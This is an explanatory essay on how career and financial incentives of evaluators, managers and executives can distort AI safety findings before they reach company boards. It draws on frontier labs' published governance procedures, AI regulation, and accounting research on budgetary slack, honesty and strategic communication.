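# How reviewer incentives in layered safety reporting distort what reaches decision makers

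## How a safety finding reaches a board, and who is rewarded for what

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The people who run these tests seldom decide what to do about the results. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the results go into a report that passes through managers and executives. An executive or a board then decides whether the company trains the model further, uses it internally or releases it. Everyone on that route has a personal stake in the decision, such as pay, shares, a promotion or a reputation for good judgement. Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem in company budgeting for about half a century.

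An *evaluator* is a person or team that tests a model and is the first to learn of a safety finding. The *decision maker* is the executive or board that decides what happens to the model. A *reviewer* is anyone between them who can approve, edit, summarise or hold back the finding. A *layer* is a level at which someone can change the report before passing it on. The report is often a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use.

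Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates what a safety case looks like in practice. Its chapter on misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, some of which split into sub-claims. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. A director can follow such an argument from claim to claim but is unlikely to have time to redo the tests that support it.

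That gap is *private information*, meaning what a reporter knows and the recipient cannot easily check. One example is how hard the evaluators pushed the model. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, kept on its policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model is harmless or that the test was half-hearted, and the person who ran the test is best placed to know which. The gap widens when findings depend on judgement. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

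### Anthropic's procedure, from draft to board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, is the ninth version since September 2023. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the models in earlier reports.

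Suppose an evaluator finds that a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons fails more often than the company had assumed. Anthropic's own subject-matter experts carry out the risk assessment and write the report, so the finding first becomes a passage in a long draft, presumably with several authors.

Next the company asks its staff, and usually trusted outsiders, for feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters may use the comments to revise the report. The report and the feedback then go together to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy.

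Once the two executives have approved a Risk Report, they must promptly share their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a separate body of trustees, created by Anthropic, with the power to elect directors. The board therefore ordinarily learns of the weak safeguard after the executives have decided what to do about it.

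The exception is when a decision to release a model relies heavily enough on marginal risk analysis that it plays a "major role", in which case the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for arguing that a model adds little to the danger because other developers' models already pose the same risks. Two executives alone can therefore accept an argument that the safeguard holds well enough, but the board and the Trust must also agree if the main argument is that the safeguard is weak but a rival's is no better. This gives an executive who wants to keep control of the decision some reason to prefer the first argument. Whether marginal risk plays a "major role" is a matter of interpretation, and the policy makes such judgement calls part of the Responsible Scaling Officer's job.

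The feedback goes to the board with the report, so a colleague's written objection reaches the board even if both executives think it is mistaken. The duty to send feedback does not cover early drafts. If the drafters soften the passage about the safeguard before the feedback round, the board will see the original wording only if somebody recorded it in a comment. At least 200 employees receive the final report unredacted, and a reader outside the chain may notice that a result is missing. Until July, the unredacted report went to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a minimally redacted one. Anthropic also briefs the Trust regularly, lets it call for outside review, and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously.

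Risk Reports come out two to four times a year, but safety findings can emerge at any time. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The approval steps described above apply to Risk Reports. For decisions on particular models, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approval under the policy, and the next Risk Report must review internal deployments made in the meantime and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. An evaluator who finds a problem a week before a launch therefore probably depends on fewer readers than one whose result goes into a regular Risk Report.

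### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties and refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

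The newer framework also requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the document. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This practice helps a worried evaluator, who does not have to prove the danger. A credible doubt can be enough if it reaches the people who decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

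Google DeepMind has a longer reporting line because it belongs to a much larger company. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils approve the response to a dangerous capability, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These councils sit below the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The third version of the framework, from September 2025, calls for a review of the safety case before an external launch once a model reaches a critical capability level. It extends these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

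At all three companies, executives or internal councils act first, but the companies differ in what the board receives without asking. Anthropic's directors receive the whole Risk Report with its criticisms attached. OpenAI's committee can see the process and has the right to ask for more, but that right is less useful to directors who don't know there is anything to ask about.

### Duties under the EU Code and California's SB 53

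Two sets of rules now apply to these procedures. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Frontier model developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how internal governance ensures that they follow this process. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It lets each company decide who signs off and in what order.

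The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Code covers internal roles in much more detail than the California act. Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk (to a board committee, for example), for managing it, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for giving independent assurance that the process is sound. In the Code's model arrangement, an executive such as a chief risk officer does the monitoring, and that executive should not also run research or product development. One of the Code's signs of a healthy risk culture is that staff incentives and the independence of risk staff discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. This is closer to a rule about rewards than anything in the California act,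 but it is an indicator of good practice and does not set a pay scheme.

In response to both regimes, OpenAI has made OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk. Material changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days. Neither regime requires the board to receive an evaluator's estimate in the evaluator's own words.

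### What each layer stands to gain or lose

Public records contain good information about rewards for people at the top of the reporting chain, but almost none about rewards for those at the bottom. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its seven co-founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. According to the same article, another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. A co-founder's *residual stake*, the share of the final gain or loss that falls on that person, is therefore about 1.4%, or about 0.3% if the whole pledge comes out of those shares. If a launch adds $1 billion to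 the company's value, a co-founder gains about $14 million on paper before the giving and about $3 million after it. A co-founder may also care about the value of the pledged shares, because it affects how much there is to give.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the Trust's single share carries no economic rights. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it added that existing trustees choose new ones, who have no financial stake. These statements are about the trustees, not the directors they elect to the board.

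Some of those directors also run the company. The prospectus lists chief executive Dario Amodei as a board member and president Daniela Amodei as its chair. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), uses the company's charter to show that the board had seven seats before the share sale. The Trust filled four of them, though one of those four was vacant. With six directors in place a vote can tie, and the chief executive breaks ties. He can therefore approve a Risk Report as an executive, receive it as a director and, if the board splits evenly, cast the deciding vote on what to do about it. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not pick, so public investors cannot vote out a board for delaying a model, though they can sell their shares.

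Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework contains any rule on salary, bonuses, equity or promotion for evaluators and team leads. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of a Risk Report from having a financial interest in the company, but this rule doesn't cover the employees who draft the report or the executives who approve it. Only the second column of the table below is documented, and the rest is inferred from the positions people hold.

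| Layer | On record | Launch | Delay | False alarm | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | No rule on pay or promotion in either company's framework | Gain on any equity held; little personal credit | Friction with product teams; some credit among safety colleagues | Loses standing, and the next warning counts for less | Guilt and damage to a professional name, if anyone traces the miss to the test |
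| Team lead | No rule on pay or promotion in either company's framework | Targets met, a better case for promotion | Missed targets, awkward questions from above | Answers for the evaluator's judgement and for the lost time | Shares the blame with those who approved the report |
| Founder-executive (Anthropic) | About 240 million shares each, 80% of equity pledged, per Lichtenberg | Higher company value, revenue, prestige | Lost lead over rivals; possible credit for caution | A costly decision that is hard to defend afterwards | Large losses of share value and reputation; legal exposure |
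| Director (Anthropic) | Trust elects a majority; two executives are members, per Anthropic | Credit for the company's growth | Pressure from executives and investors | Looks overcautious | Loss of reputation; possible lawsuits |
| Trustee (Anthropic) | No financial stake, per Anthropic | No financial gain | No financial loss | Strained relations with the company | Loss of reputation |

Executives do sometimes choose delay. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reported that on November 30, 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards, and that OpenAI announced a similar step. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described a pause in the general release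 of new advanced models, though the company could be doing both. Anthropic's chief executive made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues there that caution also benefits a company, because many recruits joined over some responsible practice and rivals adopted such practices once they lost candidates over them. Amodei has an interest in that account, but it is plausible, and it implies that a delay can earn a company goodwill. That goodwill goes mostly to the person who announces the delay, and whoever wrote the uncomfortable paragraph that led to it may get none.

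False alarms and missed dangers also differ in how easily anyone can recognise them. When a company holds a model back because of a warning, nobody sees what would have happened if it had been released. Evaluators whose warnings were right and those whose warnings were wrong have all held up a launch, and they look much alike to the people above them. A missed danger is discovered only if harm follows and someone connects it to the report, perhaps long after the people involved have changed jobs. The rewards of a launch come sooner and are much easier to attribute.

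Incentives can push a report toward alarm or toward release. Many evaluators presumably chose the work because they worry about AI, and those whose reputations depend on finding problems may lean toward alarm. In the reporting layers responsible for launch dates, incentives are more likely to favor release.

### Why budgeting is a useful comparison

Every year a factory manager tells headquarters what next year's output will cost. The manager knows the machines, staff and suppliers, but headquarters has only the manager's figures to go on when it divides money between factories. If the manager's bonus depends on coming in under budget, a high figure is safer. If the manager wants approval for a new production line, a low estimate of its cost may work better. In both cases, a subordinate with private information files a report, a superior uses it to allocate resources, and the decision affects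 the subordinate.

Safety reporting has the same structure as budget reporting. The resources are computing power, staff time and permission to launch, and the reported figure is an estimate of risk. The comparison is useful because budget reporting is easy to study in a laboratory, where an experimenter can give a participant a known cost and measure to the dollar how far the participant's report differs from it. Nobody has that kind of access to an AI company's release decisions.

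| In budgeting | In safety reporting |
|---|---|
| Factory or division manager | Evaluator |
| Superior who can approve or reject the request | Reviewer, such as a team lead or executive |
| Headquarters or owner | Decision maker |
| The true cost, known to the manager | The evaluator's own estimate of the risk |
| Budget request | Safety case or risk estimate |
| Highest cost at which headquarters will fund a project | *Release threshold*, the reported level of risk at or above which the company holds a model back |
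| Padding in the request | *Slack*, such as extra time asked for or an easier safety target |
| Actual spending at the end of the year | Whether the safeguard failed, if anyone finds out |
| Profit that the owner loses | Harm to the company and to outsiders |

The match is weakest in the last two rows. A padded budget mostly costs the owner, who therefore has a strong reason to look for the padding. If a model helps someone carry out an attack, much of the damage falls on people who own no shares and never saw the report. A decision maker who cares only about the company then has less reason to look for understated risk than a factory's owner has to look for overstated costs. Lawsuits, regulation and conscience make the company bear some of that damage, but far from all of it.

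A risk estimate is also harder to check than a factory budget, which headquarters can compare with the bills at the end of the year. If an evaluator puts a risk at 5% and nothing happens, the estimate may have been right, too high or too low, and for rare catastrophes there won't be enough cases to tell which. Remedies that depend on comparing the report with the outcome therefore work much better for factory budgets than for estimates of these risks.

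### An invented example with numbers

One invented case makes these incentives easier to follow. A company has built a safeguard into a new model and plans to invite outside testers to attack it after release. The evaluator believes there is a 30% chance that they will break it within 90 days. The release threshold is 20%, so the board holds the model back if the figure that reaches it is 20% or more. Three reporters come before the board: the evaluator, then the team lead, then the executives, who file a single report together. Each of the three reads the report from below and files a figure of their own. A launch is worth $10,000 to each of them, in whatever form it comes, and a delay is worth nothing. (No real company's numbers lie behind these.)

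If all three pass the 30% figure along unchanged, the board holds the model back and each forgoes $10,000. A drop of 11 percentage points anywhere along the line, to 19%, is enough to make the board release the model, and each of the three then collects the money.

The outcome of one launch will reveal little about whether anyone changed the figure. Suppose an observer initially thinks 30% and 19% are equally likely to have been the right estimate. If the testers break the safeguard, the observer should raise the probability that 30% was right to about 61% (odds of 30 to 19). If the safeguard holds for the full 90 days, that probability should fall to about 46% (odds of 70 to 81). If the board holds the model back, the 90 days after release never begin, and the evaluator's 30% stays untested unless the company pays someone to attack the unreleased model.

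## Slack: asking for more than one needs and promising less than one can do

In many companies, subordinates help set the targets they have to meet. Accountants call this participative budgeting. It lets headquarters plan with subordinates' private information, provided they tell the truth. But headquarters usually also judges subordinates against those targets, so they gain from easy ones.

*Slack* is the gap between what a reporter expects to need or achieve and the easier figure that the reporter asks for. For output or performance:

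slack = expected performance − agreed target

For money, time or staff, slack is the amount requested minus the amount the reporter expects to need.

Suppose a factory manager expects to make 100 machines next year and earns $50 for every machine above the target. If the factory makes 100, a target of 100 earns the manager no bonus, but a target of 80 contains 20 machines of slack and earns $1,000 for the same work.

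Uncertainty gives managers a second reason to build in slack. Suppose output could land anywhere between 85 and 115 machines, and headquarters offers $5,000 for reaching a target of 85 or $11,000 for reaching 100. The first bonus is certain, while the second is roughly a coin toss worth about $5,500 on average. A manager who cares only about the average picks the harder target, but one who dislikes risk may well prefer the easier target, which has 15 machines of slack.

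### What the experiments found

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that slack can be useful because spare resources help an organisation absorb shocks. Michael Schiff and Arie Lewin, writing about budgets in 1970, were more worried that slack raises costs and reduces profits, though they thought that taking part in budgeting could lead subordinates to share what they know. Agency theory, the economics of people who act on someone else's behalf, came later. Its standard form assumes that people care only about their own pay and leisure, and so predicts that a subordinate whom nobody can check will take all the slack available.

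S. Mark Young tested parts of this theory in a 1985 laboratory experiment. According to *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002), Young found that risk aversion was an important cause of slack and that private information had no significant direct effect on it. However, when Young let the superior know how much a participant could produce, the participant reported more social pressure to be truthful, and those who felt more pressure built in less slack.

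In a 1988 study by William Waller, participants had an obvious incentive to set their own budget low, because they earned the most if they set it at zero. On average, they set it at 80% of what they expected to produce.

Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, used an experimental setting that many accounting researchers have since copied. A participant plays a manager who learns the actual cost of production and asks headquarters for money to cover it. Headquarters knows only the range in which the cost lies. Under what the researchers call a trust contract, it pays whatever the manager requests, and the manager keeps the difference. There is no production task, so effort and luck play no part and any padding is a deliberate misstatement. Hobson, Mellon and Stevens (2011), in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, report that participants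 in the 2001 study gave up money to report their costs honestly or partly honestly, and did not lie more when lying paid more.

Partial honesty needs a measure, and researchers adopted one from the same study. The *honesty score* is 1 minus the share of the available slack that a reporter takes:

honesty score = 1 − (reported cost − actual cost) ÷ (highest possible cost − actual cost)

If the actual cost is $1,200, the highest possible cost is $1,500 and the manager asks for $1,350, the score is 0.5. The manager has lied, but for only half the extra money available. Agency theory can't account for that behaviour. A person who cares only about money should score 0, and one who will never lie should score 1.

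People also hold back from lying when the task has nothing to do with budgets. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a participant rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. That held even when experimenters multiplied the payoff by as much as 500.

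A more recent budgeting experiment is much less encouraging. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, Church, Kuang and Liu (2019) gave 81 undergraduates a version of the trust contract. Costs ranged from $1,000 to $1,500, and participants kept 10% of any slack. Some reported in dollars and others in pounds of steel, at a known price of $1 per pound. Some were paid in cash and others in tokens that they exchanged for cash minutes later. The average honesty score was 0.26 for those who reported in pounds and earned cash, 0.12 in both token groups, and 0.07 for those who reported in dollars and earned cash. On average, the groups took between 74% and 93% of the available slack.

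One possible reason is that headquarters was imaginary, so nobody lost anything when a participant padded a request. The researchers deliberately left out a second person so that concerns about fairness wouldn't affect the results. They explain that the groups differed because thinking in dollars makes people focus on self-interest, while tokens make a lie easier to excuse. Whatever the reason, partial honesty seems to depend a good deal on the setting, so a company would be unwise to count on a fixed amount of it.

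### Honesty, reputation and fairness

People may pass up slack because they dislike lying, because they want others to think well of them, or because they want the other party to get a decent share. In a reporting line, a dislike of lying should restrain an evaluator even when nobody can check their work, while concern for reputation should do so only when others can see what the evaluator does.

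Stevens designed an experiment to separate conscience from reputation. Fifty-two students decoded numbers into letters over five paid three-minute rounds. They set their own budget before each round and earned $1.35 per round plus five cents for every unit they produced above that budget. By the last round they were producing about 15 units, so a budget of zero earned them about 75 cents more than a budget of 15. They read in the instructions that the company wanted budgets to match their forecasts, but that they were free to choose.

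Stevens varied what the manager, played by the experimenter, could see. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about the manager's opinion of their budgets and whether it would have been unethical to set a budget well below the forecast.

| What the manager saw | Average slack in the last round | Concern for reputation (1 to 7) | Ethical concern (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and previous output | 36% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
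| Budget only | 26% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Neither | 60% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Participants were less concerned about their reputation when the manager saw less, but their ethical concern hardly changed. With other factors held constant, each extra point of concern for reputation was associated with about 5 percentage points less slack, and each extra point of ethical concern with about 7. Among participants whose manager saw nothing, only the measures related to ethics predicted who built in less slack. Slack was higher when the manager saw past output as well as the budget than when the manager saw only the budget, though the difference could be due to chance.

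Participants gave their ratings at the end, so those who had padded little may have claimed a principle after the fact. Hobson and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this explains everything. They compared these participants, who built in 41.1% slack, with others whose pay rewarded accurate budgets and who built in only 3.6%. The group that padded more was also the one that, on average, judged heavy padding to be unethical, whereas people making excuses for themselves would have tended to say the opposite.

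A bigger worry is that slack had not settled by the fifth round. When the manager saw nothing, more participants took the maximum as the rounds went on. In every group and every round, some people took all the slack and others took as little as they could, so the averages describe few of them well. Seventy-five cents is also much less tempting than a share of a launch. On the other hand, Stevens expects reputation and ethics to matter more in real organisations, because employees have careers to protect and the students spent only an hour with a stranger.

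Some apparent honesty comes from wanting to look honest. In *Honest Lies*, a study of self-reported die rolls, 95% of participants were willing to bear a cost to keep up an honest appearance, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. Once they had established that appearance, people cheated as much as they could. Abeler and his co-authors, in the working paper behind their 2019 article, give more weight to conscience. They conclude that people tell the truth mainly because they want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

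Wanting a fair split can give a manager a reason to lie. Under a trust contract, an honest manager hands the whole surplus to headquarters, so a manager who wants an even split has to overstate the cost. Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, separated honesty from fairness by having half the subordinates state what a project cost and the other half propose how much profit the superior should get, which involved no claim of fact. The money at stake was the same, and the superior could reject the proposal in both cases.

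When subordinates did not know how much the superior started with, those who stated a cost took 41% of the available slack and those who proposed a split took 61%. When they did know, and could compare the two sides' earnings, the figures were 49% and 56%. Honesty therefore reduced the slack taken by 20 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second. Being able to compare earnings apparently led some people to think less about telling the truth and more about dividing the earnings fairly.

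Most of this evidence comes from students. In *The effect of stakeholder type and non-monetary incentive*, Maruszewska and Nowak (2025) asked 267 people with accounting experience in Poland whether they would approve a hypothetical budget that understated costs to satisfy a parent company, investors or production workers. Such a budget looks better than the facts, so it is only a loose match for slack. Still, 43% were unwilling to approve it, and 55% called it unethical. Participants were somewhat more willing when the case described them as expecting a pay rise and wanting nobody to object to their work, a detail that explained about 3% of the variation in their answers.

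### Slack in time, scope and thresholds

In safety work, slack can favour caution or speed. An evaluation team that expects testing to take eight weeks may ask for twelve, which is four weeks of slack. The team might use the extra time to investigate odd results, or the time might only protect it from blame for a late report. The same goes for extra staff and computing power.

A product team is more likely to make promises than requests. If it expects a safeguard to stop 97% of attacks but commits to 90%, the slack is 7 percentage points. A late change to the model could then let through three times as many attacks, 9% instead of 3%, and the team would still report that it had met its target.

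Evaluators can also build slack into the scope of an evaluation. If their managers reward them for finishing on time, they may promise to test five kinds of attack when they could test eight. Their report will look complete because it covers everything they promised. Readers would notice the three missing kinds only if they knew what the team could have tested.

Padding also harms teams that don't pad. Suppose an executive learns that teams usually ask for 50% more time than they need, and starts cutting every request by a third. A team that needs eight weeks gets them if it asks for twelve, but gets only a little over five if it honestly asks for eight. After one rushed evaluation, an honest team has good reason to ask for twelve next time.

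The experiment by Douthit and Stevens suggests an easy precaution. A manager can ask evaluators how long they expect the work to take before asking how much time they want. The first question calls for a statement of fact, and some people who would willingly bargain over a schedule will be reluctant to lie. This won't stop everyone from padding their requests, and it may help less when a whole team gains from the extra time. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers report less honestly when colleagues share the benefits of slack.

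Capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company owes extra safeguards, are harder to judge because the company helps to set them and knows more than anyone outside about what its next model will be able to do. Suppose it expects that model to score 60 on a test of dangerous laboratory skills. A threshold of 55 would require new safeguards now, while a threshold of 80 would put them off for at least one model. If the company sincerely believes that the danger begins at 80, that threshold is right, however convenient. The difference is slack if the company's experts believe that the danger begins at 55 and it chose 80 to give itself room, but the published number would be the same in either case.

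California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a company may be in breach if it falls short of ambitious promises, but not if it promises little and delivers it. This makes promises more reliable, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

### Anthropic's change from three months to six

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It also required tests whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, had grown fourfold. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule and lengthened the three-month interval to six.

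The company's reason was that the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. The 2024 compliance review, in which Anthropic admitted that some of its tests were weak, partly supports this. Anthropic had also finished one set of evaluations three days late, and both lapses are what one would expect from rushed teams.

A sceptic would point out that Anthropic sets this target, has to meet it and knows best how long the tests take. It missed a deadline by three days and then gave itself three more months. If it could have produced sound evaluations every 93 days, a limit of about 183 days contains about 90 days of slack. If sound evaluations take 170 days, the slack is less than two weeks. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer, and the missed deadline doesn't show which, because some of the tests that came in three days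 late were the weak ones.

In Anthropic's favour, the fourfold rule still required an early test of any much larger model, so the longer wait mainly affected gradual improvements to existing models. The new policy also said more about what a sound assessment had to show, including a serious effort to draw out what a model could do. A team seeking only to reduce its work would probably not have added that requirement. But Anthropic gave only a reason for thinking three months too short. It did not explain why it chose six months rather than four, or why it did not add evaluators instead. Outsiders could have estimated the slack if Anthropic had published how long each stage of testing took.

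### When a margin is worth having

An evaluator who expects to need eight weeks and asks for ten may be doing the job properly, just as engineers build bridges to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. Accounting researchers accept that slack can be legitimate. Douthit and Stevens distinguish the slack that managers build in so that they can beat a budget from spare capacity that helps an organisation cope with uncertainty. Field research by Kenneth Merchant, which Stevens cites, suggests that superiors sometimes allow slack to encourage coordination, motivation and innovation.

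Whether the decision maker knows about a margin matters more than its size, which doesn't show what kind of margin it is. A request for "ten weeks" and a request for "eight weeks, plus two because two of our last five rounds had to be repeated" are for the same amount of time. An executive who receives the first can only accept the figure or guess how much of it is padding. The second lets the executive look up the last five rounds, ask for unused time back, or decide that the launch is worth the risk of going without the extra two weeks.

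Anthropic's 2023 policy disclosed a margin of this kind. The company aimed to design tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. It tested at every fourfold increase, and chose six to leave some room for training to continue while evaluators worked. Outsiders could see both the margin and the reason for it, even if they disagreed with the number.

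Disclosure works less well if the reporter also chooses the labels. In *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward*, Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens (2019) had participants playing managers receive money from investors, learn a production cost that the investors could not see and choose their own pay. Managers returned more to investors when an accurate report listed pay and production costs separately than when it gave only a total. When managers could decide what to list under each heading, they reported some of their pay as production costs and returned no more than with the total alone. In a second experiment, managers could choose the format, and about 70% chose the detailed report that they could manipulate, even though they could have avoided lying by reporting only a total. On average, managers in the first experiment did not consider this relabelling dishonest, but investors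 did.

An evaluator could be tempted to call slack a "margin for uncertainty" and might feel no guilt about it. The stated reason for a margin therefore has to be something another person can check, such as the record of repeated tests.

Evaluators have one good reason to hide a margin, which is that an executive under pressure to launch will cut whatever looks optional, and two weeks marked as a margin look more optional than two weeks included without a label in a request for ten. But a hidden margin protects the testing only until executives suspect it, after which they may cut every request, padded or not. A company that wants evaluators to disclose their margins has to make disclosure safe for them. It could agree before testing starts who may cut a margin, and require that person to put the reason in the safety case, where the board will see it.

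## Shading: moving a risk estimate toward the answer that is wanted

*Shading* means moving a reported estimate away from one's own belief toward a preferred answer. In safety reporting, the estimate is usually of risk, and the preferred answer is often anything on the convenient side of the release threshold. Shading differs from slack, which is extra room in what people ask for or promise. An evaluation team that expects to need eight weeks and asks for twelve has built in slack, but if it also tells its manager that it expects the work to take twelve weeks, it is shading.

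A wrong figure can also be an honest mistake. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) uses "error" for a manager's mistakes in judging how a project is going, "bias" for the tendency to make it sound better than the manager thinks it is, and "distortion" for the two combined. An evaluator who reports a 30% risk as 19% may have made an error or may be shading, and readers can't tell which from a single report. They might be able to tell from a large number of reports, because there is no reason for honest mistakes to cluster around the company's threshold.

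### When shading pays

In the invented example at the start, the evaluator believes the risk is 30%, the release threshold is 20%, and a launch is worth $10,000 to the evaluator. The example left out the disincentive to misreport. People dislike lying, they may get caught, and making a false figure look well supported takes work. Small changes can pass as rounding, but large ones require ignoring test results, so it is reasonable to assume the disincentive rises faster than the size of the change. A simple model makes it proportional to the square of the difference between the believed risk and the reported risk.

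Call the evaluator's belief x, the threshold T, the value of a launch b, and the cost of misreporting c for each squared percentage point. An honest report at or above T costs nothing and earns nothing. The cheapest report that gets the model released is just below T, and it costs about c(x − T)². An evaluator who cares only about these gains and costs therefore shades when

c(x − T)² < b

or, put another way, when the belief is less than √(b ÷ c) above the threshold. With c at $50, that distance is about 14 percentage points.

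| Evaluator's belief | Cost of reporting just under 20% | Gain from doing so | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | None needed | None, since the model is released anyway | 15% |
| 22% | $200 | $10,000 | Just under 20% |
| 30% | $5,000 | $10,000 | Just under 20% |
| 35% | $11,250 | $10,000 | 35% |

The evaluator shades findings just above the threshold first and the most alarming ones last. If the launch were worth $500, the evaluator would shade down beliefs of up to about 23%. At $10,000 the limit is about 34%, and at $20,000 it is 40%. A board may therefore read "19%" about a model whose evaluator believes the risk is 33%. An evaluator who wants a delay makes the same calculation in reverse and may report 17% as 20%.

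Across many reports, shading toward release should leave few estimates just above 20% and many just below it. The same pattern can also arise innocently, because a team may improve a safeguard until its honest estimate falls to 19% and then stop, since the company requires nothing more. Telling the two apart requires examining how the estimates reached their final values or what happened afterwards.

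A board that expects shading can correct for it. If it knew b and c exactly, it could announce a threshold of 6% while secretly accepting risks up to 20%. Evaluators who believe the risk is below 20% would find it worth reporting just under 6%, and those who believe it is higher would not, so the board would make the decision it wanted every time. But if an evaluator honestly reported 12%, the board would hold the model back, even though it is willing to accept a 12% risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds the same problem in a more general model. Readers who expect exaggeration discount what they read, so honest reporters look worse than they are, and nearly everyone exaggerates although few readers are fooled.

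### How much an uncheckable message can carry

If evaluators want a launch whatever the risk and face no penalty for misreporting, every evaluator in the example reports a figure below 20% and the board learns nothing. But most evaluators do care about the risk. They may want the board to respond sensibly to it, with a little less caution than the board would choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) derives how much someone with such preferences can credibly communicate when no message carries a penalty and nobody can check whether it is true.

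In the standard example, the true state lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reporter sees it and sends a message, and the board then picks a level of caution. The board's ideal level is higher than the reporter's by a fixed amount, d, which economists usually call the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and its own ideal.

An exact figure is not credible here. If the board believed it, the reporter would do better by reporting a figure d below the true one. The board would expect this and add d back, and the reporter would then subtract more. A rough category can remain credible because changing it has a large effect. A reporter who replaces "medium" with "low" may make the board far less concerned than even the reporter wants.

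For the categories to hold, a reporter exactly on the boundary between two of them must be equally happy with the board's response to either. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, shows that each category must then be narrower than the one below it by 4d. The categories have to fit between 0 and 1, and the narrowest must still have some width. The largest possible number of categories is therefore the largest whole number N for which

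2N(N − 1)d < 1

| Gap between the two ideals (d) | Most messages the board can tell apart | What each covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, 0.87 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.7, 0.7 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Everything |

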